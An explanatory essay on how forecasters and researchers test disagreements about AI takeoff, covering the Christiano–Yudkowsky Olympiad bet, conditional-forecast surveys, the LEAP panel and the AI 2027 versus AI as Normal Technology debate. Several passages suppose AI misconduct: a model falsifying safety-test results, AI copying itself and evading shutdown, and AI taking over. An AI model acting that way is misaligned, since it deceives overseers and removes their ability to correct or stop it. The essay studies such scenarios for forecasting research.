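They also had trouble agreeing on what a step meant. Christiano wanted to discuss the point at which AI makes AI research go twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a narrow program helped design a chip that sped up researchers' work, and whether journal editors had to get faster too. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the whole field, bottlenecks included. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could measure the rate of AI progress, so he would have had nothing to estimate if someone had asked him for a probability at this step.

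In a later comment, Yudkowsky explained why he and Christiano had found so few differences. He described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as one in which smooth growth continues until it smoothly ends the world. Both would extrapolate the same trends for the next few years. Their stories differed almost entirely in a late step that neither expected to observe until shortly before the ending.

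In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried again. Yudkowsky had seen a paper on EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from far less practice than its predecessors, and thought the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view. Christiano estimated the improvement at about fourfold, after a twofold one the year before and a fourfold one before that. He also said he expected steady progress mainly where many people were working on something valuable, and few people cared about learning Atari games quickly. That is a reasonable limit on his claim, but it shows why they should have agreed on the test before seeing the result. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he tried to name an event that would test their views, he was told that the present was too unlike the future Christiano had in mind.

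They then compared forecasts of machine translation for 2024. Christiano expected good, cheap real-time translation that earned its makers little money, and Yudkowsky expected much the same. Yudkowsky suggested looking for disagreements about the past instead, and they went back to how human intelligence evolved.

### One forecast and what it was worth

They did find one near-term disagreement, over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave a chance of less than 8% that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He wrote that many other questions were more relevant to takeoff, but that the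 two of them had failed to find a disagreement on any.

Even an exam result needed careful definition. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted rules on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, partly correct answers earned nothing, and the developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems. He and Yudkowsky had never settled whether an attempt made later in 2025 would count. Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a version that counted later attempts.

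On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. It solved all but the last and hardest of the six problems. Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and the market resolved to "yes".

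Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so its occurrence should double an observer's odds that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster. Christiano called this one bit of credit. Someone who thought the two equally good beforehand should now think there is a 67% chance that Yudkowsky is better. The result can't justify a larger shift, and this shift applies to the wider dispute only if their views on takeoff produced the two forecasts.

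For the most part, they probably didn't. Christiano first thought gold by 2025 was out of the question, then raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Little money had gone into theorem proving, so his claim about steady progress in crowded fields didn't apply to it. A commenter suggested multiplying the odds by 1.05 instead of 2, and Christiano largely accepted that doubling was too much, since neither man had thought hard about the question.

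But in the same post, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That implies he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that wasn't. He expected to change his mind less if the AI won in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

| How much the result counts | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes | 30% becomes |
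|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's advance estimate for hard takeoff | 2.3 | 70% | 50% |
| The full ratio of the two forecasts | 2 | 67% | 46% |
| The commenter's suggestion | 1.05 | 51% | 31% |

The last row seems closest to right for the takeoff dispute, given where the forecasts came from. An observer who gave Yudkowsky's view of takeoff a 10% chance would need seven independent wins at the full ratio to reach 90%, or about ninety at the commenter's ratio. After the result, one reader said he had lost track of which underlying views had produced the disagreement.

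The bet was also lopsided. If no AI had won gold, an undecided observer would have moved only from 50% to 52% in Christiano's favour, because both men had thought gold unlikely. Two people can learn more from a single forecast by choosing an event that one thinks likely and the other unlikely. If one gives it 80% and the other 20%, the odds on which of them is right change by a factor of four whether or not it happens.

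## Asking experts to forecast the points of difference

Yudkowsky and Christiano waited years for a mathematics contest result that turned out to be weak evidence about takeoff. People can check beforehand whether an event would change their minds by making conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else has happened. An example is the chance of catastrophe if AI systems take over AI research by 2028. Since 2023, researchers have asked several groups of experts for such forecasts.

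### Turning a step into a question

A forecaster who reads that "the newest model falsifies safety results" doesn't know which models count, who has to notice, or by when. In the invented story, that step might become:

> By 31 December 2029, will METR or a government AI institute publish a finding that a model sold by one of the five largest developers falsified the results of a safety test?

But the company in the story keeps the results to itself, so the question would resolve as "no" even though the event had happened. A forecaster's answer therefore depends on both whether they think models falsify results and whether they think outsiders find out. Two people who answer differently should ask about each separately.

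A resolution rule can also exclude an event that seems to fit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The suspension was still informative for anyone who mainly wanted to know whether governments would act against a model they considered dangerous.

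### When an indicator narrows a disagreement

Suppose Maria puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and Tom puts it at 1%. They choose as an indicator whether independent testers will find before 2031 that AI systems can copy themselves and evade shutdown.

| | Maria | Tom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the indicator | 60% | 10% | |
| Catastrophe if it occurs | 30% | 8% | 22 points |
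| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 5% | 0.2% | 4.8 points |
| Catastrophe, as things stand | 20% | 1% | 19 points |

Each person's probabilities must be consistent with each other. Maria's overall probability is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%, and Tom's is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.2% ≈ 1%.

Maria and Tom are now 19 points apart. If the testers find these abilities, the gap will grow to 22 points. It will shrink to 4.8 points if the testers find nothing, because Maria will then give up most of her worry. On average, Maria and Tom give a 35% chance that the testers will find the abilities, so the expected gap once they know the answer is 0.35 × 22 + 0.65 × 4.8, or about 11 points.

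Now suppose both give the indicator the same chance, p. Write M₁ and M₀ for Maria's probability of catastrophe with and without the indicator, and T₁ and T₀ for Tom's. The expected gap is

p(M₁ − T₁) + (1 − p)(M₀ − T₀) = [pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀] − [pT₁ + (1 − p)T₀]

The right-hand side is Maria's overall probability minus Tom's, which is the gap they started with. So the expected gap doesn't shrink, however dramatic the event. For instance, if Tom also gave the indicator 60%, his overall probability would be 4.9%, and both the initial gap and the expected gap afterwards would be 15.1 points. This assumes that Maria's probability stays above Tom's in both cases. If their order reversed in one of them, the expected gap would be larger than the initial one.

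A person's swing is how much higher their probability of catastrophe is with the indicator than without it. When the two people give the indicator different chances of occurring, the expected gap falls by half the difference between those chances times the sum of their swings. Here that is 0.25 × (25 + 7.8), or 8.2 points. A good indicator is one that the more worried person considers much more likely than the other does, and that at least one of them would take as strong evidence of danger. If the two would react in opposite directions, their swings partly cancel.

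Confident sceptics can't expect their forecasts to rise much. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

The Forecasting Research Institute put such questions to two opposing groups in April and May 2023. Experts and superforecasters had disagreed widely about AI in its earlier tournament, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments. The new project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the fullest account.

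In the tournament, all the sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The organisers chose the concerned group from people they expected to say more than 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most attended sessions where they could question experts. The two groups argued on a forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with an opponent in which they summarised each other's views.

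Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the resulting questions, and about an hour each on four.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
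| The same after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range after eight weeks | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

"Catastrophe" here meant human extinction, or a collapse so severe that the population stayed below one million or yearly output stayed below $1 trillion for a million years. The disagreement remained under a looser definition. For AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

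Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public, not to anything the sceptics had said. Each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group would have, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

### The best cruxes they found

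The table gives median answers for five of the questions, all of which resolve by 2030. The medians in a row can come from different people, so unlike Maria's numbers, they don't have to be consistent with each other.

| Event | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptical | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptical: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
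| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| American economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

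The testing question, which named ARC Evals (now METR), did the most to bring the groups together. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions.

Even so, it would remove only about 5% of the disagreement in the median pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. Blake thought the finding had a 15% chance of occurring, and Yael 31.5%. Yael would move to 30.5% if it occurred and 19.4% if it didn't. Blake would stay at about 0.2% either way, so the expected gap of 22.7 points would shrink by only about one point. The gap between Maria and Tom would shrink much more because they disagree more about the indicator and both would react to it.

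As with Maria and Tom, most of the expected convergence comes from the possibility that the testers find nothing by 2030, which would reassure the concerned group. If the testers did find these abilities, not everyone in that group would be alarmed, because some thought it would be a hopeful sign that testers were good enough to catch them in time.

On other questions, the groups would have moved further apart. If respected alignment researchers became much less worried, so would most of the concerned participants, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates at all. Both groups thought the researchers were unlikely to change their views this way, so it probably won't happen, in which case the concerned group would become more worried. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change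 their minds. Participants presumably expected such people to have seen good evidence, but didn't trust the other side's experts as much.

Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including those on economic growth and on whether the American government would require testing of AI before deployment. Learning the answer to the growth question wouldn't have changed these people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe, even though arguments about near-term growth are common.

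Conditional forecasts can be unreliable. Asked how likely catastrophe would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two events, the median concerned participant gave 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% in the one-hour version. The concerned group also expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet several members lowered theirs that same spring because of the political response to AI.

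### Disagreements beyond 2030

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed more about what would follow and how soon. One participant suggested asking about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

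| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in those thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(These are medians too, so the columns don't add up.)

The groups nearly agree about the next thousand years. Many sceptics were confident that AI wouldn't go disastrously wrong this century, but not that it would go well. Some thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, or that society might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely.

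The groups' median dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future were also 405 years apart, at 2045 and 2450. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked whether this would include a case where people choose to follow AI advisers that really do represent their interests. Some of the gap may come from different answers to that question.

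The concerned group gave a 43% chance to economic growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave it 2%. Despite this gap, the question was a poor crux, because learning the answer would widen the disagreement in the median pair. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower one, and four no change. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI had arrived.

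### Which failure stories researchers find likely

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett ran the survey in which AI safety and governance researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and judged which kind of scenario had led to it. The full breakdown gives a separate figure for each takeover scenario.

| Story | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence, or the "brain in a box" | 16% |
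| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | 18% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | 16% |
| War and misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

Refuting the "brain in a box" scenario therefore addresses about a sixth of what these researchers fear. The "Other" row is inflated because several respondents who chose it described variations of the first three scenarios.

The averages don't show whether the researchers fall into camps. An average of 16% could mean that everybody gives the story a 16% chance, or that one researcher in six is certain of it and the rest dismiss it. The researchers also answered on the assumption that the catastrophe happens, so two people with identical answers could still differ a hundredfold on how likely the catastrophe is.

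### A panel that answers every month

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to find out what different groups believe about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It plans to run the panel for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

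Some waves cover a step that failure scenarios rely on. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes questions about whether AI that improves AI could lead to an explosion in capabilities.

The panel also works with three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. A moderate scenario lies between them.

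The institute misreported the first question about these scenarios. Respondents had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the closest to what happened, but the report presented those shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is almost no chance that a majority will choose it. After criticism, the institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The news site AIgazine gave the experts' odds of rapid progress as 23%, probably making the same mistake. Another critic objected that respondents had to pick one of the three scenarios, with no option to answer "none of these".

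The scenarios are more useful as conditions for forecasts. In the ninth survey wave, in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert's estimate for 2100 is five times higher in the rapid scenario, so the speed of progress matters a good deal. But even in that scenario, where AI has overtaken the best humans, this expert gives a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe. Most of the expert's doubt about failure stories is therefore about what happens after very capable AI arrives. The question covers only mass deaths, so a story in which people lose control but survive wouldn't count.

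The groups largely agreed about smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A failure story that includes one such accident is therefore not very controversial until the harm spreads beyond it.

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they would, the median expert expected this agreement by 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, so it would be misleading to quote 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI without saying that it assumes agreement before 2100.

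The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, but before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

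The tenth wave was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes ten more years of life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress. The panel forecasts both large benefits and a higher risk of catastrophe in the rapid scenario, so a story meant to appeal to such people probably has to include both.

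### Would faster AI research change everything?

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about two steps in a typical takeoff story: automated research makes AI progress three times as fast, and this transforms society. They surveyed ten superforecasters and eight people with experience forecasting AI, five of whom had a relevant degree or had done machine learning research.

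The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computing power, and new algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

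| Chance that progress becomes three times as fast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects by 2027 | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concludes that seeing whether AI becomes competitive at such projects would resolve most of this disagreement, but that is true only if AI does become competitive. Suppose both groups give AI a 20% chance of becoming competitive, and treat each group's medians as one person's forecasts. If AI fails, the experts stay at about 20% and the superforecasters drop to 5.5%, so the gap grows from 12 points to about 14. The expected gap across both outcomes is still 12 points, just as it stays the same when Maria and Tom give an indicator the same probability. To show that the projects are a crux, the survey would also need each group's probability that AI will succeed at them.

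A benchmark of day-long research tasks turned out to be uninformative because many participants already expected AI to reach human scores on it by 2027, so they wouldn't learn much when it did.

The larger disagreement was over what faster progress would lead to. The survey covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy consumption in one year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median forecasts were above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The two groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. The experts mostly took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow the effects.

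### What researchers say would change their minds

Surveys with fixed questions can miss the event that would matter most to a respondent. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger instead interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

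When the interviewers asked researchers what milestones or evidence would change their minds, coding came up most often. One professor wanted to see an AI write 10,000 lines of code without mistakes. Others mentioned AI discovering new algorithms, or tools that make researchers ten times as productive. Such milestones may show whether AI will automate research, but not whether that ends badly. In the 2023 collaboration, the median sceptic put catastrophe at 0.12% whether or not a milestone in AI coding occurred.

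Fifteen researchers distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. A step like "AI does most AI research" could therefore become two questions, since AI might run nearly all the experiments while people still choose which ones to run.

Seventeen of the 25 thought companies would increasingly reserve their most capable systems for themselves or for governments. If they are right, the public may not see the evidence that would settle these questions. A forecasting researcher described another difficulty with "red lines", the thresholds at which governments should act: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. Turning a step in a scenario into a forecasting question involves the same trade-off between concreteness and relevance.

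Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had seen earlier objections fail. Academics said that in their culture, talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot, and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Each side therefore has evidence the other lacks and a social reason to hold its view.

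### How much weight to give the answers

The organisers of the 2023 collaboration deliberately chose people who disagreed. This is a sensible way to find cruxes, but it means that the 20% and 0.12% don't represent AI researchers or forecasters in general. Most of the sceptics had proven records of forecasting short-term questions, and most of the concerned participants worked on AI or its risks, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between the two groups comes from forecasting skill, technical knowledge or social circles.

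Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations, although the interviewers asked for people who would disagree. Researchers who dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion are less likely to spend an hour discussing it, so the sample may underrepresent them.

The two groups also put in unequal effort. The sceptics' 80 hours are good evidence that they engaged with the case for concern. The concerned group spent a median of 31 hours and had no comparable reading list, so the evidence that they engaged with the case for doubt is weaker. A fairer design would assign both groups the same amount of reading and pay both for the same number of hours.

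Agreement between experts would count for more if experts had a good record on such questions, but most of the evidence about forecasters' accuracy covers geopolitical events up to two years ahead. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI won gold in 2025, which was closer to the experts' forecast but outside the range between the two.

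A single number can also hide what a person doesn't know. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. One person might report the lower figure and another the higher, even though they know the same things about the die.

Organisers can guard against this by asking for the lowest and highest probabilities a participant would defend. If a sceptic gives 0.01% to 5% and a worried researcher gives 3% to 40%, they may disagree less about the evidence than about which number to report when evidence is scarce. No indicator due by 2030 is likely to settle that disagreement, so the organisers should ask how each participant chose their numbers before writing more questions about AI.

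## When opposing camps compare their futures: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In the surveys, organisers wrote the questions and people from both camps answered them. In 2025, people who had written two widely read and opposing accounts of AI's future compared their expectations directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written *AI 2027* with others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University had set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the Knight First Amendment Institute published two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared.

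Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" doesn't mean they think it is unimportant. They reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

### Limits inside and outside the AI system

Narayanan and Kapoor restate their argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They see a long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society, with four stages:

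1. Developers build a more capable model.
2. Companies turn it into products.
3. Users learn what the products are good for and change their habits.
4. Organisations and governments change their structures, rules and laws.

Each stage has its own speed limit. Almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. An AI system can't remove such limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside the system. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does manage to improve itself.

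AI as Normal Technology also argues that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard. This argument is largely separate from the paper's claims about the economy, so a reader can accept those claims and still doubt it.

AI Futures Project defends *AI 2027* in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that *AI as Normal Technology* lists. The scenario requires quick adoption only by the AI companies, the government and the military, not by hospitals or law firms. AI companies face little regulation and are skilled at using their own models, so they can adopt new ones in few steps. Once they have superintelligence, it could help with the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. AI Futures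 Project thinks control without alignment suits AI of roughly human level, but compares using it against a superintelligence to relying on ordinary web encryption against the Mossad.

The two camps disagree about why self-driving cars took so long to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a program learned chess by playing itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars took over two decades because companies can't let cars learn by crashing. They see this as a limit set by the real world. The *AI 2027* team answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They conclude that the delay came from a flaw in the software, which needs too much data, and that better AI will need less.

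The two camps disagree even about the present. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions were different, so both figures could be right. Someone could check by asking the same doctors both questions.

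A reader who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view would probably stop believing the invented story at its fifth sentence, in which copies of the model run data centres and much of the army's logistics by 2030. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their essay, so they haven't said how fast they think an army would adopt it. The two accounts therefore can't be compared on that step, although *AI 2027* treats the military as one of the three adopters that matter most.

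### The workshop and the joint essay

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI research. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended and tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near term. To everyone's surprise, they found none, though they still disagreed wildly about the long term.

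Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which both camps rewrote until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It lists eleven points of agreement. The first five are mostly predictions, and the rest concern safety and policy. Five of the eleven are particularly useful for finding what the camps still dispute.

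| Both camps agree that | They still dispute |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists | Whether strong AGI is likely within about a decade |
| AI may beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much those scores say about practical use |
| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Whether such flaws last five to ten years or much longer |
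| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls are enough for superhuman AI |
| A secret, rapid rise in AI capabilities would be dangerous | Whether automated AI research would cause one |

Strong AGI here means AI that can learn, adapt, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, but faster and cheaper. The camps also agree that if somebody develops and deploys it in the next decade, the world will not be normal at all, but they disagree about whether it is coming. They agree about its effects partly because of how they define it. An AI that adapts to new work as well as the best humans has, by definition, overcome many of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. They doubt that anyone can build such a system inside a laboratory, and think it would need a long period of feedback from the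 real world. Someone who wants to test the disagreement should therefore define a system by what it does in a laboratory, such as running all of a company's AI research, and ask what would happen outside the laboratory.

The word "probably" also hides a disagreement. All five authors expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely", since their median dates at the time were between 2030 and 2035. Someone who gives strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and someone who gives it 1% can both say it probably won't. As with the Olympiad bet, one outcome would be much stronger evidence than the other. The odds between their views would shift by a factor of 40 if strong AGI arrived before 2029, but by only about 1.65 if it didn't. The workshop was meant to find events that one side confidently expected and the other confidently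 didn't. A list of exact probabilities might have revealed weaker disagreements that were still worth recording.

The policy agreements don't depend on any of this. Both camps want AI companies to explain their safety measures, independent auditors to examine the models, and governments to build up their own expertise. They also think current AI shouldn't control critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such common ground more important than agreement about the future, because even the easy policies will be hard to put into practice.

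One reader of the joint essay asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The reader also described a useful test case in which AI handles 60% to 70% of the work of AI research, including coding, debugging and running experiments, but people still have to supply the creative ideas. Would that still be a normal technology, or would it be enough to start a takeoff? The essay doesn't answer this, although its authors said they were working together on measures that would distinguish the two futures.

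### Four models of automated research

Such measures are hard to find because the workshop participants had different models of how automation would proceed. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's account of the workshop, reports that they often talked past each other for this reason (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | What AI takes over | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of AI research, and eventually all of it | It becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as fast as with humans alone |
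| Fizzle | A growing share | Each improvement becomes too hard to find, and capabilities level off early |
| Amdahl's law | Only certain tasks, such as coding | The remaining tasks hold everything back |
| Expanding pie | Many tasks, but progress keeps creating new ones for people | It may be very fast, with people still central |

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science about how bottlenecks limit speedups. Suppose coding and running experiments take 80% of the time in a research project, and AI does them ten times as fast. The project then takes 20% + 8% = 28% of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the coding and experiments instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. Under the explosion model, AI soon learns to do the other 20% too.

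All four models can look alike at first, because AI's share of the work rises in each. Each camp can also explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software that connected the models to the computer. As AI takes over more research tasks, the fast-progress camp expects each gain to speed up the next. The slow-progress camp answers that these tasks are unusually easy to specify and check, so AI is only approaching the next obstacle faster. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

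Participants also disagreed about whether an AI that can automate AI research could do much else. This depends on two questions:

- **How many examples does the AI need to learn a new task?** If it needs few, it can move from AI research to medicine or manufacturing without years of collecting data.
- **Does the work depend on a series of slow experiments?** If each experiment has to wait for the last one's result, even a brilliant researcher can't skip the waiting. Simulations or automated laboratories may help in some fields.

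If AI can learn from few examples and avoid the slow experiments, automated research could quickly affect the whole world. Otherwise the effects will be delayed, and governments could respond in the meantime. Whether AI can do these two things seems a more promising question than most, because researchers can measure how many examples an AI needs without first agreeing on a model of takeoff.

The workshop also produced a list of indicators:

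| Kind of evidence | Examples | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Long tasks, "messy" tasks with no clear measure of success, learning on the job | Hard to define, and only indirectly about AI research |
| Tests of research skill | Engineering, running experiments, having ideas, setting strategy | Unlike real work, and missing for ideas and strategy |
| Signs inside companies | Spending, hiring, the size of the tasks staff give to AI, the gap between internal and public models | Often late, secret or inconsistent |

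Toner and colleagues consider three indicators valuable and fairly easy to collect: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the pace of AI research progress, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. They warn that there may be little data on the hardest skills, such as setting a research strategy, until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggest watching how quickly AI moves from doing engineering to running experiments, and from running experiments to coming up with ideas.

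An indicator is more useful if each camp states in advance what it expects. For example, someone who believes in the expanding pie should expect researchers to keep taking on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old kinds. If the researchers' list of tasks only gets shorter, that counts against the model. Someone who relies on Amdahl's law could name the tasks they think AI won't manage and the maximum speed-up this implies. They could still explain away a failed prediction, but others would see how often they did so.

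### Does the method favour one camp?

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection to comparing stories. When the *AI 2027* authors ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will be much like 2025. The *AI 2027* authors then ask about 2035 or 2045, and see the lack of concrete scenarios as a weakness. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of forecasting "only a meaningful activity within [the *AI 2027*] worldview". A writer can work out the future from AI's future capabilities if the technology itself determines what happens. But if the outcome depends on how people and institutions respond, many different futures remain possible, and a detailed story about one of them offers false comfort.

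They call the predictions about technology in Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* eerily accurate, but say that the ones about social effects were mostly not even in the right direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. They also draw an analogy to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

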